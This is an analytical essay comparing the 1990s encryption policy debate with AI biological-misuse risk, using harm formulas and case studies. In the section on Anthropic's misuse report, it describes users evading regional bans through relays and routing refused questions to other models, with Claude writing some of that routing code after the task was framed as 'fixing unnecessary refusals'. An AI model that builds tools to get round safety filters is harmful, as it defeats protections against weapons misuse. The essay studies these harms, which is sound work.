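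Hersh also reported causes that had nothing to do with encryption. Cable traffic is much harder to intercept than radio. Most of the world's calls, emails and faxes were still unencrypted, and the NSA was collecting more than it could use. Its managers had estimated that the agency had enough storage for three years of internet traffic, but it filled up in 11 months. Outside experts who inspected the agency for the Senate intelligence committee put much of the blame on its senior civilian managers. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Agency* also treats cheap encryption as one of several pressures, along with new types of communications link and threats from small terrorist groups.

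The NSA would have missed some events for these other reasons, and those events do not count towards i. The value of a is also hard to estimate. A warning about India's tests would have prevented them only if Washington had then persuaded India not to go ahead. Some policymakers wanted all the intelligence they could get, while others said it added little to their decisions. Members of the National Research Council's committee disagreed about this, even those who had held senior government posts.

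### What the members with clearance concluded

Supporters of the government's position often appealed to secret information, which their opponents could not answer. Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearance, and the committee received classified assessments of the value of signals intelligence. The cleared members concluded that the country could debate encryption policy reasonably without the secrets. The council explained that classified details mattered for particular operations but were "not central to making policy arguments one way or the other". The public still had to take 13 people's word for this, but officials could no longer plausibly say that anyone who saw the files would agree with them.

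The committee accepted that encryption would significantly impair some criminal investigations and would probably make the intelligence agencies less effective. It still concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages.

One reason is that the two formulas include only the harm from encryption. Encryption also protects trade secrets from spies, and banks and power grids from intruders. Preventing such attacks is part of what police and security agencies do. In *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, the computer scientist Denning (1997) gave the example of an intruder who intercepts a password and uses it to make a fraudulent transaction. A full account would subtract the crimes encryption prevents from those it helps to hide.

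The committee also thought that encryption would inevitably spread, and that export controls could slow the spread of products but not contain the knowledge behind them. It therefore recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government relax export controls step by step, keeping some to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

The committee's "on balance" conclusion was a judgement by well-informed people, not a calculation. The committee thought the benefits of strategic intelligence were too subjective for a formal cost-benefit analysis to justify any given level of spending on it. Someone who considered a missed warning more serious than the committee did could reasonably disagree with its conclusion.

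### From a wish to kill to an attack

The supposed harm from AI begins with someone who wants to cause mass death but does not know how. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses the writer Holden Karnofsky's idea that few people have both the ability to make a biological weapon and the desire to use one. AI could give the skills to people who already have the motive. The model would supply part of the missing knowledge, and the attacker would still have to get the materials, make the laboratory work succeed and deliver the weapon.

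expected harm = N × k × m × l × d × h

N is the number of people or groups who try in a year, and k is the chance that one of them obtains the necessary knowledge. The chances of success with materials, laboratory work and delivery are m, l and d, and h is the harm that a successful attack does. The marginal harm is this product with AI minus the same product without it. If AI changes only the chance of obtaining the knowledge, from k₀ to k₁, then:

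marginal harm = N × (k₁ − k₀) × m × l × d × h

A large gain in knowledge therefore does little harm if the other steps almost always fail.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a shorter version. They multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also starts with attackers who make little or no use of AI, then uses experts' estimates of how far a model would change each factor.

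AI could change more than k. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two effects. A model may lower the barriers to what experts can already do, which would raise N, k and perhaps l. It may also help experts make something worse than anyone could make before, which would raise h. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly divides the risk of catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and severity. It examines how more wars, other than those between great powers, would affect that risk, and expresses more confidence in a rise in success rates than in a rise in attempts or severity.

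The factors also vary with the attacker. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a person working alone gains mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and still lacks expertise and practical means. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment to make use of the same information. States may gain proportionally less because they are already so capable, but a small improvement in a state's capability may matter more. Because a single average for all attackers would hide these differences, a better estimate would calculate the product for each type and add the results.

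### The ceiling on concealment harm

In the police formula, N × w × r × h is the harm that surveillance prevents when nobody uses strong encryption. The remaining factors, e and s, are shares, so they cannot be greater than one. The marginal harm of encryption therefore cannot be greater than the harm that surveillance was preventing. If wiretaps prevent ten murders a year, encryption that defeats every wiretap can lead to at most ten more murders a year. The intelligence formula has a similar limit, N × i × a × h.

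The only firm upper limit on capability harm is the number of people alive. If nobody could have carried out an attack without AI, all the harm from that attack is added by AI. The amount of harm depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do, and AI could increase all three.

This difference in kind does not determine which harm is larger. The ceiling on concealment harm may be very high. If reading one message would have prevented a war, encrypting that message can do as much harm as the war. A harm without a ceiling may still be tiny if k₁ is hardly greater than k₀ or if m, l or d is close to zero.

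### Where the distinction blurs

The ceiling assumes that encryption does not change the number or severity of planned crimes. In practice, encryption also helps groups organise. Conspirators in several countries can arrange by encrypted email what they once had to arrange through meetings or couriers. If they had avoided the phone only because they feared wiretaps, the ceiling still holds once it includes the crimes that fear of surveillance had deterred people from planning.

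This limit on harm does not hold where encryption gives criminals something other than secrecy from the state. For instance, the same mathematics can prove who sent a message, which would help a criminal network whose members have never met. That is a capability harm, though probably a small one. The National Research Council judged that this use of cryptography does not create the dilemma for the police that secrecy does.

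Open-weight AI models also cause a concealment harm, because their developers cannot see how people use them. As with the FBI's problem, the marginal harm from that privacy is limited to what monitoring would have prevented, which here means attacks that a company hosting the model would have noticed and someone would then have stopped. This harm is smaller where monitoring works badly, as when Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on some platforms.

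According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. For open-weight models, the code therefore puts more emphasis on safeguards before release. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is one for a hosted model open to the public, less than one for a model restricted to vetted users, and possibly more than one for open weights. The factor combines both kinds of harm, because open weights weaken refusals as well as monitoring.

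AI may also make plotters harder to notice by reducing the number of people they need. A biologist they try to recruit, for example, may report them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sophisticated attackers may value AI agents partly because the agents reduce the opportunities for detection.

The fear of mass-casualty weapons also predates AI. Clinton administration officials told the National Research Council's committee that encryption could help foreign governments and companies hide the development of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. McNamara said immediate decontrol would make it harder to catch people who spread such weapons, terrorists and drug traffickers, among others. The concern had a precedent in 1988, when President Reagan disclosed NSA decryptions of Iraqi military messages to prove that Iraq had used poison gas against the Kurds.

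The worst outcome in the 1990s argument could be as bad as the worst outcome in the AI argument, but the two arguments differ in who could bring it about. Encryption could hide a weapons programme only for a government or group that was already able to run one, while an AI model might increase the number of people who could.

### Substitutes, reversibility and victims

Encryption adds little harm if investigators have good substitutes for reading messages. They can often still find out who called whom and when, even if they cannot tell what was said. Criminals also have other ways to try to evade a wiretap. Australian police told the Walsh review of suspects who carried 30 or 40 SIM cards, and in one case 140, so that they could keep changing their phone's identity. If such methods already defeat a wiretap, encryption adds no further harm.

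In the AI chain, the marginal harm is small if attackers have good substitutes for the model, such as textbooks, search engines or a recruited specialist. Each of these raises k₀ and so reduces the difference AI makes. A rival company's model is also a substitute, so if every developer compares its new model with those already on sale, each release may add very little harm while the total keeps growing. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety framework uses the idea of "marginal risk" to take account of other developers' behaviour. Comparing every model with a world without AI would reveal the growing total, but it would not show what one company's decision changes.

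Defenders against biological attack also have measures that do not depend on controlling AI. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which lowers m regardless of which model the attacker used. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this screening but notes that the methods have to keep adapting as AI changes what attackers can design.

Governments could not recall encryption software, just as developers cannot recall open weights. By December 1996, one survey had identified 1,393 encryption products from 862 companies, according to Denning. But some of the damage from encryption is temporary. The police can keep an encrypted disk until they find the key, and American codebreakers spent years on Soviet messages from the 1940s, which eventually exposed spies in the US atomic programme. The Walsh review expected strong encryption to cause a major slowdown in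 what the intelligence agencies could read "for a period", but did not specify how long.

A spreading disease is much harder to undo. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets biological weapons made with AI apart because the agents reproduce themselves and because an attack costs far less than the damage it can do. The first reason applies only to agents that pass from one victim to another, not to chemicals or toxins.

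The harms would also fall on different people. Losing a police wiretap would harm the people those criminals go on to hurt, while losing NSA intelligence would mostly harm the United States and its allies. Michael Froomkin, a legal scholar quoted in Stender's *Too Many Secrets* (1998), argued that the United States had the most to lose from widespread encryption because it was presumably the best in the world at intercepting communications.

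Some foreigners would have welcomed that loss of intelligence. The NSA said its intelligence had been worth tens of billions of dollars to American industry over several years, and the companies on the other side of the deals involved had good reason to encrypt. An epidemic started with an AI model's help would have no such beneficiaries, and it could reach countries that had no say in how a company or another government released the model.

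### Do the AI threat models skip the hard steps?

Sceptics say that the case for AI harm relies on the easiest step in the chain. Developers can show that a model answers difficult questions about biology, which is evidence about k. They then describe the deaths an attack would cause, which is h. Attackers have mostly failed at the steps in between, which are obtaining materials, laboratory work and delivery. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists but still failed with biological weapons.

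*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that there is little or no public evidence for several of the proposed routes to harm. For example, it found no published experiments on whether attackers could use AI-written code to take control of automated laboratories. It also cites OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1 models. OpenAI reported that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes hands-on skills the models could not replace.

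The objection is mathematically sound. Anterola and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, applied their method to biological weapons and found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. This supports the sceptics' complaint that evidence is missing, but it does not show that the risk is negligible.

Those who take the risk more seriously reply that the hard steps depend partly on knowledge. Much laboratory work fails for reasons that an experienced colleague could spot, and a model may be able to spot them too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has warned that such troubleshooting could speed up the efforts of terrorist groups. Experiments are needed to find out how far advice can replace tacit knowledge. Multiplying together the chances of success at each step also ignores the fact that a group can try a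 step again. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65 per cent. Advice that shortens the time between attempts, or improves each one, can help a patient group a good deal.

A model may also help a little with many steps of an attack. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judges that ESM3, an AI model for protein design, could plausibly make four of them easier. It cites earlier mathematical work by Sandberg and Nelson, who argued that making several steps easier in effect reduces the number of steps. If, for illustration, each of the seven steps had a one-in-two chance of success, the whole attack would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Raising the chance to three in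 four for one step would multiply that figure by one and a half, and doing so for four steps would multiply it by about five. The argument is weak in its inputs, because the paper itself describes its judgement that ESM3 could help with four steps as subjective.

The sceptics' evidence is also getting old. OpenAI's o1 is two years old, and Anthropic's assessments of its own models have since become less reassuring. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to coordinate longer stretches of biological work soon, possibly through cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers. Using such a laboratory would reduce an attacker's need for practical skill, but the attacker would depend on a company that could refuse the job or call the police.

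The FBI's case had a similar gap. Freeh could show that nobody would be able to read a properly encrypted message, which is evidence about e, and he could describe terrible crimes, which relate to h. He said much less about how often the police would have had a wiretap in place, or how often they would have had no other way to stop the crime. But someone could have begun to estimate those shares from the government's records of decades of wiretapping. There are few past attempts at the later steps of a biological attack, so both the developers and their critics have to rely much more on experiments and expert judgement.

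## Reported cases: criminals who encrypted and users who asked AI for help

The FBI offered its cases as proof that encryption was already doing harm, while Anthropic offered its biological cases as evidence for a narrower claim, that researchers linked to states it distrusts were evading its controls to do work with both peaceful and military uses. Freeh listed four investigations for senators in July 1997. Two months later, Denning and Baugh (1997), in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described how several of the best-known encryption cases had turned out, using replies they had collected from police officers and computer investigators. They were sympathetic to the FBI and warned that encryption "could become a serious threat to law enforcement", but they reported that it had not stopped most of the investigations they had heard about.

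### Ames and the airliner plot

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, kept encrypted files on his computers. According to Freeh, Russian intelligence had told Ames to encrypt the files he was going to hand over. The FBI seized the computers but found no keys. *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) reports that Ames had used ordinary commercial software and that an investigator broke the encryption with a program from AccessData, a company in Utah. The key was KOLOKOL, Ames's code name and the Russian word for "bell".

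A stronger algorithm would not necessarily have protected Ames's files, because an investigator can guess a password that is a familiar word instead of trying every possible key. Investigators were able to read the files and said that the case would have been weaker without them. The prosecution succeeded, and neither Freeh nor Denning and Baugh suggested that encryption had helped Ames spy for longer.

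Ramzi Yousef belonged to the group that bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. His laptop, found in Manila, contained encrypted files about a plan to blow up 11 American-owned airliners in the Far East. Investigators decrypted the files. Much of the same information was also in unencrypted documents, and Denning and Baugh concluded that prosecutors could have convicted him on those alone.

They still thought the case showed a real danger. If there had been no unencrypted documents and some of the plotters had still been free, hundreds of people might have died because investigators could not read the laptop. This is a reasonable worry about future cases, but Freeh had presented both Ames and the airliner plot as examples of harm that the police were already suffering. His written statement left out that investigators had read the files, so a senator who relied on it could easily have supposed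 that they were still locked.

### Aum Shinrikyo's records

Aum Shinrikyo is the only well-known case from the period that involved both encryption and a mass-casualty weapon. The sect's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 12 people and injured about 6,000, according to Denning and Baugh. Japanese authorities seized the sect's computers and found records encrypted with RSA, which uses one key to scramble data and another to unscramble it. They could read the records without breaking RSA because they found the key on a floppy disk. The files contained plans to use weapons of mass destruction in Japan and the United States, and Denning and Baugh had heard that this evidence was crucial to the investigation.

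Encryption could have contributed to the attack by hiding it only if the police had obtained the sect's files or intercepted its messages beforehand and failed to read them. Denning and Baugh do not report that this happened. The police cannot read the files on a computer until they seize it, whether or not the files are encrypted. In the police formula, w is the share of planned crimes in which the police have a tap or search in place. For these records w was zero, so the marginal harm from encrypting them was also zero.

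Encryption did not help the sect make the gas either, because keeping records secret does not help purify a chemical. Members at different sites may have used encrypted messages to coordinate their work, but the files Denning and Baugh describe were stored records. Anyone who blames encryption for the attack would need to show that such messages existed and contributed to it.

The more plausible danger came after the attack. Members of the sect might have been preparing another one, with the plans in files that investigators could not open. Denning and Baugh call the authorities lucky to have found the key, and they are right that nobody should count on a terrorist leaving it on a disk. It is hard to say how much depended on that luck, because the files recorded plans and intentions, which do not show that an attack was about to happen, and the police already knew whom they were looking for.

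Key recovery would probably not have helped, because a group willing to build its own nerve gas plant could presumably have installed a free encryption program that lacked it.

Aum is therefore weak evidence for the FBI's argument, and Freeh did not mention it in his July 1997 statement. The sect's failure with biological weapons is more useful for the argument about AI, because it shows that a group can want to kill thousands of people and have plenty of money but still lack the skill.

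### The Cali cartel and the locked organiser

In 1997 Denning and Baugh told senators that the Cali cartel, a Colombian drug-trafficking organisation, was encrypting its telephone calls. Two years later they wrote only that the cartel was "reputed" to do so. Equipment taken from the cartel in 1995 shows that it took trouble over secrecy. The equipment included radios that distort voices, video phones that let callers check each other's faces, and devices that scramble data sent by modem. Denning and Baugh do not describe any call that agents recorded but could not understand, or any shipment that got through as a result, so their account does not show whether encryption changed the outcome of a case.

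Freeh's statement comes closer to the evidence the FBI needed, which was a case of encryption defeating a wiretap already in place. He said a major international drug trafficker had recently used a telephone encryption device to frustrate court-approved surveillance. But he did not name the trafficker or say how the investigation ended, and the police may have caught the suspect by other means.

Most of the investigators who spoke to Denning and Baugh had not yet seen large criminal groups use encryption much. Using it took time and staff, and the groups generally felt safe enough without it. A Dallas detective said that the big drug dealers were switching between cloned phones, which imitate another customer's phone, to stay ahead of the police, rather than encrypting their calls.

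Senator Charles Grassley described a very different case at a hearing in June 1997. An 11-year-old boy in the Denver area had killed himself after being sexually abused. He left an encrypted personal organiser, which investigators believed might contain information about the man his mother suspected. The police could not crack the password, and the investigation had been on hold since February 1996. They still could not read the organiser in September 1997.

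This is the only one of the five cases in which encryption is known to have held up an investigation for long. The delay may have left a man free to abuse other children, though nobody knew whether the encrypted organiser contained his name. The victim had encrypted it, a situation that Freeh's warnings about drug lords and terrorists do not cover. His remedy, key recovery, still fits this case better than any of the others, because a child with an ordinary electronic organiser, unlike a terrorist, would have had no reason to avoid a product that included it.

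### Less famous cases

Encryption did more damage to some less publicized investigations. Denning and Baugh heard of campus police who suspected a professor of trafficking in child pornography but gave up because they could not decrypt the professor's files. In a US Customs case, swindlers had allegedly taken more than $60 million from at least 300 victims. An investigator defeated two of the three encryption systems but said that substantial incriminating evidence was still out of reach. In Maryland, the police suspected a man of forging documents but could not open the relevant file, so he was convicted only on drug charges.

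These cases support the FBI's claim that encryption obstructed police work. However, the FBI's best-known examples were far from its best evidence. Ames, Yousef and Aum were involved in espionage or mass murder, and the authorities were able to read their files. In the cases where investigators could not read the files, the suspected crimes were serious, but far less so than an attack on 11 airliners.

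Another problem with getting the key from a suspect is that he can warn others. The Dallas police arrested a member of a ring that dealt Ecstasy, and he gave them the password to his encrypted address book. While out on bail he warned his associates, which made the addresses less useful. With key escrow, the police could have read the address book without his knowledge.

In another case, AccessData had 24 hours to decrypt files from a safe house of a Bolivian terrorist group that had killed four US Marines. It took 12, and the police caught the terrorists. The files used custom encryption, and AccessData could not have broken a well-designed 128-bit system. Denning and Baugh expected such successes to become rarer as companies built stronger encryption into ordinary products. The 1990s cases show that encryption had done little harm so far, but they are therefore weak evidence of what would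 happen once criminals used better software properly.

### Five groups of scientists and their use of Claude

The users in the biological section of Anthropic's September 2026 report were working scientists and, in some cases, the people who sold them access. The company found some of them because its filters had blocked a request, and others by investigating accounts that evaded its ban on users in certain countries. The table describes the scientists' work in general terms.

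| Field of research | Users | What Claude contributed | What the filters did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous | Virologists on an unauthorised platform, with work planned at a military institute | Later, editing of research documents and code for the platform | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
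| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Help with planning, data analysis and writing, over thousands of messages | Restricted the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A customer of a reseller, applying for a grant at a state-associated laboratory | A complete draft of the application in about an hour | Let it through |
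| Venom molecules, for painkillers and other medicines | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Help in building a catalogue of molecules and a program that designs new ones | Let most of it through |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Computer design work and quarterly progress reports | Let most of it through |

Anthropic could establish that these people hid their locations, used false or anonymous accounts and, in the chikungunya case, had a system that sent a rival company's model the questions Claude would refuse. It could also read much of what they wrote. But it could not establish why they were doing the research. Studying how a virus might become more dangerous can help scientists recognise a natural threat or develop a vaccine, but it can also help them create the threat.

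Two details looked suspicious but have possible innocent explanations. The chikungunya application presented the researchers as civilians although a military institute was to host the work, but military institutes also work on protecting troops from disease. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in official reports, but scientists often keep unpublished work to themselves. The venom project had an explicit medical purpose, and the research on smallpox's relatives focused on weakening a virus.

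Anthropic argues that it proves little if a user states no intention to do harm, because a sophisticated user would hide it. It gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where thousands of scientists worked without knowing that their research was for weapons. The example shows that even a sincere researcher may be working for a weapons programme. But if both a stated intention to kill and an ordinary medical purpose are compatible with a weapons programme, hardly anything in a chat log could clear a scientist of suspicion.

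Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, was less cautious than Anthropic. In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for weapons, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing it. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, kept closer to the report and wrote of "potential instances". Nothing that Anthropic published shows that any of the five projects was for a weapon, though Weber may turn out to be right.

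The models' contribution is just as hard to assess. Anthropic estimated uplift most explicitly in the bird flu case, where it judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical and the uplift limited. Claude drafted a grant application in an hour, which must have saved a lot of work, but the researcher already had, or expected to have, a high-containment laboratory and live viruses, and could presumably have written the application more slowly without Claude. Claude's help with the venom and toxin projects was closer to the science. Anthropic does not say how far those researchers would have got with other software.

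These users were experts backed by institutions, whereas the danger Amodei described in 2023 was that a model would supply missing knowledge to people who could not otherwise make a weapon. If AI adds to the risk here, it does so by helping capable people work faster and perhaps design something new.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with other companies to take down the relays that disguised the users' locations, and told the authorities and other AI developers what it had found in the chikungunya case. The platform's operator in that case was back within days of the ban. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator had described the task as fixing unnecessary refusals. A company can cut off a hosted model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it is harder to keep out one determined customer.

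Anthropic said it banned the users behind the venom and toxin projects for evading its regional restrictions. It could prove the evasion but not that the biology was harmful. Its filters had let most of the work through by design, because they were meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

### Missiles and drones

The same report describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The purpose is much clearer in most of these. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Volz writes that the context suggests the group was the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

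A small, probably freelance team in Russia used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval, and tested parts of the software on real hardware. One Chinese user wrote a program for planning attacks on air defences and changed its standard scenario to targets in Taiwan. Another Chinese user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. The other two cases concerned buying equipment for Russian customers and collecting published information about foreign weapons.

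None of these is a mass-casualty weapon in the sense used in the AI debate. But the cases show that people building weapons use commercial AI models and come back for help when a test goes wrong. Biosecurity experts worry about this kind of troubleshooting. An AI model is also likely to be most useful for the software in a weapons project, because it can write the software itself, while in biology someone still has to do the laboratory work.

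Anthropic says the developers already had expertise and hardware, and that its safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemeni group's requests. The group had also built simulation software that ran without Claude. So even where the purpose is clear, it is unclear how much later the rocket would have flown without AI.

### Plots that reached the police

In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped a doctor at a toll plaza and found illegal weapons and four litres of castor oil in his car, according to The South First's *NIA files charges against three including Hyderabad doctor over bioterrorism conspiracy*. India's National Investigation Agency alleges that he had turned his home into a laboratory for making ricin, a poison found in castor seeds, on the orders of an Islamic State handler, as part of a plan to poison people in public places. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets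 doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reported charges against the doctor and two others in May 2026. A charge sheet is the prosecution's version of events, which a court may not fully accept.

This is the real case closest to the AI companies' warning, since it involves a named chatbot, a toxin and an alleged plan to kill many people. But the chatbot's part in it was small, because the doctor had plenty of other sources of information and was stuck at the laboratory stage. *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment by the private intelligence company Indago, reports that he had detailed instructions from his handler and used both ordinary search engines and ChatGPT to look into materials and where to get them. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) notes that investigators concluded he had not yet managed to isolate any ricin.

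Plots like this are also much older than chatbots. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, mainly because the plotters produced crude and impure material. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) puts the number of biological attacks since 1970 at a few dozen, most of them fairly small. With so few attacks to compare, one more ricin plot in which somebody used ChatGPT is almost no help in judging whether AI is making such plots more common.

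Extremists can also get instructions from each other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes* describes a leader of a violent extremist group who had distributed instructions for making bombs and ricin. A court has dealt with that case, unlike the one in Gujarat, and it establishes that would-be poisoners had a human source for instructions.

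Other cases involve poison but only one intended victim. KEIB AM 1150's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reported that a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. A court has yet to establish whether that is true. If it is, the case would show that a model can help an ordinary person plan a murder, but poisoning one person doesn't require a large quantity of poison or a way to spread it.

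*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, which found that hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts later judged some of the answers to be dangerously accurate, so the model sometimes answered questions it should have refused. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, which it said it does when it believes a threat is credible. The users may have included would-be murderers, novelists, students and people testing the filters, so the total does not show how many of them wanted to hurt anyone.

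AI has already played some part in planning attacks with explosives. US prosecutors say two men who plotted to bomb a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, got help with explosives recipes from a chatbot, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. One of the two went on to bomb the clinic. The Hitavada's *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’* reports that, according to Indian investigators, a suspect in a car bombing that killed 11 people had searched YouTube and ChatGPT for how to make a rocket. The rocket searches may have had no bearing on the car bomb. The chatbot's help was more closely connected to the Palm Springs attack, but people were making explosives from published instructions long before chatbots existed.

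### What the cases leave out

Freeh and Anthropic each chose the cases they made public. Anthropic admits that its cases are not typical and calls them the "most notable and novel" it has found. It gives some idea of what it left out by reporting that a search of 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers hostile found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Denning and Baugh had asked investigators specifically about cases involving encryption, so their collection could not show how rare such cases were either.

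Selection can also hide harm. If criminals encrypt everything and make no mistakes, the police may never learn that there was a crime. Denning and Baugh's evidence came mostly from seized computers, and they had no access to secret national security cases. Anthropic also can't see some uses of AI, such as those involving other developers' open-weight models or services that keep no records. The worst cases may therefore be missing from both collections, so a short list does not prove safety. However, the possibility of missing cases does not support any particular estimate of what is missing.

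In the 1990s cases, the criminals' purpose was seldom in doubt. Ames was a spy, and Yousef and Aum's leaders meant to kill people, so the dispute was about whether encryption had made any difference. In Anthropic's biological cases, it is unclear both whether the research was for a weapon and how much the model helped. The Gujarat case is more like those of the 1990s, because the alleged purpose is clear and the doubt is about what the technology added.

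Neither kind of case shows what would have happened without the technology. Denning and Baugh saw this problem and recommended that the authorities record, for every case, whether anyone had broken the encryption, how and at what cost, and whether the investigation had succeeded anyway. Answers to those questions made it possible to conclude that Yousef's encryption had not affected the strength of the case against him.

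An AI company could keep similar records of what the user already knew, whether a search engine would have given the same answer, and whether the advice worked. But the company sees only the conversation, so it usually cannot tell what the user had read beforehand or what happened in the laboratory afterwards. A criminal trial can sometimes provide this missing information. If investigators in Gujarat recovered the doctor's chats, his searches and his handler's messages, the court could compare them to see what, if anything, he learned only from ChatGPT.

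## How often encryption stopped investigators

A few chosen cases cannot show how often encryption stopped investigators, but the FBI also gave Congress some counts. Freeh told senators in July 1997 that encryption had frustrated the bureau's court-approved surveillance 5 times in 1995 and 12 times in 1996. He added that the number of computer cases involving "encryption and/or password protection" had risen from 20 to 140 over three years.

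### What the FBI counted

The count of intercepts frustrated by encryption bears most directly on Freeh's warnings, because it covers surveillance that a judge had approved but agents could not use. Federal and state courts authorised 1,149 wiretaps in 1996, 581 of them federal, according to U.S. Courts' *Summary Report on Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 2519*. If all 12 intercepts frustrated that year were federal, they made up only about 2 per cent of federal wiretaps, up from about 1 per cent (5 of 532) in 1995.

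These percentages are rough. The federal total includes wiretaps by other agencies, so the affected share of the FBI's own wiretaps may have been higher. But Freeh may have counted some orders under the separate law on foreign agents, which the courts' totals leave out. He did not say whether "frustrated" meant that agents lost a whole wiretap or only some calls, or whether they solved the case anyway.

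The same official table lists drugs as the most serious offence in 71 per cent of the wiretap orders in 1996. Three orders in 1988 concerned arson, explosives or weapons, although the FBI's critics said there were none. There were no such orders from 1989 to 1994, four in 1995 and none in 1996. Outside the secret national security orders, encryption mainly threatened drug investigations.

Freeh's figures for computer cases look more alarming. Cases involving encryption rose from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 per cent of all the FBI's cases involving electronically stored information. The sevenfold rise was partly due to the total number of such cases doubling, from about 1,000 to 2,000. The share involving encryption still rose steeply, by a factor of three and a half.

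The figures also combine password protection with encryption. A password may stop a program from opening a file without scrambling the data, so an examiner could still read it from the disk another way. Freeh said that the cases included 56-bit DES and 128-bit Pretty Good Privacy, but he did not say how many cases involved them.

The FBI's Computer Analysis and Response Team, which examined seized computers, made an estimate for encryption alone. It told Denning and Baugh that encryption had turned up in 5 to 6 per cent of 2,000 cases in 1996, or 100 to 120 cases, based on a count at headquarters and an estimate for the field offices. If Freeh's 140 cases are from the same year, most of them involved encryption, so including passwords did not inflate his total much. Neither count shows how many of the files investigators managed to read, which is a bigger weakness.

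### The survey of 1997

Denning and Baugh tried to find out how often encryption stopped investigators. The National Strategy Information Center, a Washington think tank, had invited them to study how organised criminals used encryption, and they looked at terrorists as well. In late February 1997 they began emailing a questionnaire to an association of high-tech crime investigators, a mailing list on intelligence, and individual police officers and computer examiners. They also asked the FBI and investigators at an FBI conference on computer crime, and talked informally to contacts in the United States and abroad.

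Denning and Baugh did not claim to have surveyed every police force. Some recipients forwarded the questionnaire, so nobody could calculate a response rate. Investigators who had struggled with an encrypted disk also had more reason to answer than those who had never seen one, which would make encryption look more common than it was. On the other hand, Denning and Baugh had no information about national security wiretaps or the NSA's interceptions, which may have included the most serious cases.

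Denning and Baugh collected more than 20 incidents, too few to calculate a national total. They instead applied the FBI team's figure of 5 per cent to an estimate of all the computer examinations in the country, which gave 250 to 500 cases a year in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide. The American range implies 5,000 to 10,000 examinations. If criminals investigated by the FBI were more likely to use encryption than those caught by local police, the true number was lower. The published version, Denning and Baugh (1998), in *Encryption and Evolving Technologies*, gave only the bottom of the worldwide range, "at least 500".

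Denning and Baugh also estimated that the number was growing by 50 to 100 per cent a year. Over four years, it would have multiplied by about five at the lower rate and by 16 at the higher. Even at the lower rate, American police would have met encryption in well over 1,000 computer cases in 2000. Denning and Baugh made no estimate for wiretaps because nobody had collected the data.

Their main finding was that encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they heard about. Suspects gave up the key, or investigators found it, guessed it or bypassed the encryption. In other cases investigators used paper copies, witnesses, unencrypted files or hidden microphones. Only a few investigations had failed because of encryption, including two into intellectual property theft and one into counterfeiting. But getting into the files sometimes took months or years, and in a few cases cost an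 agency hundreds of thousands of dollars.

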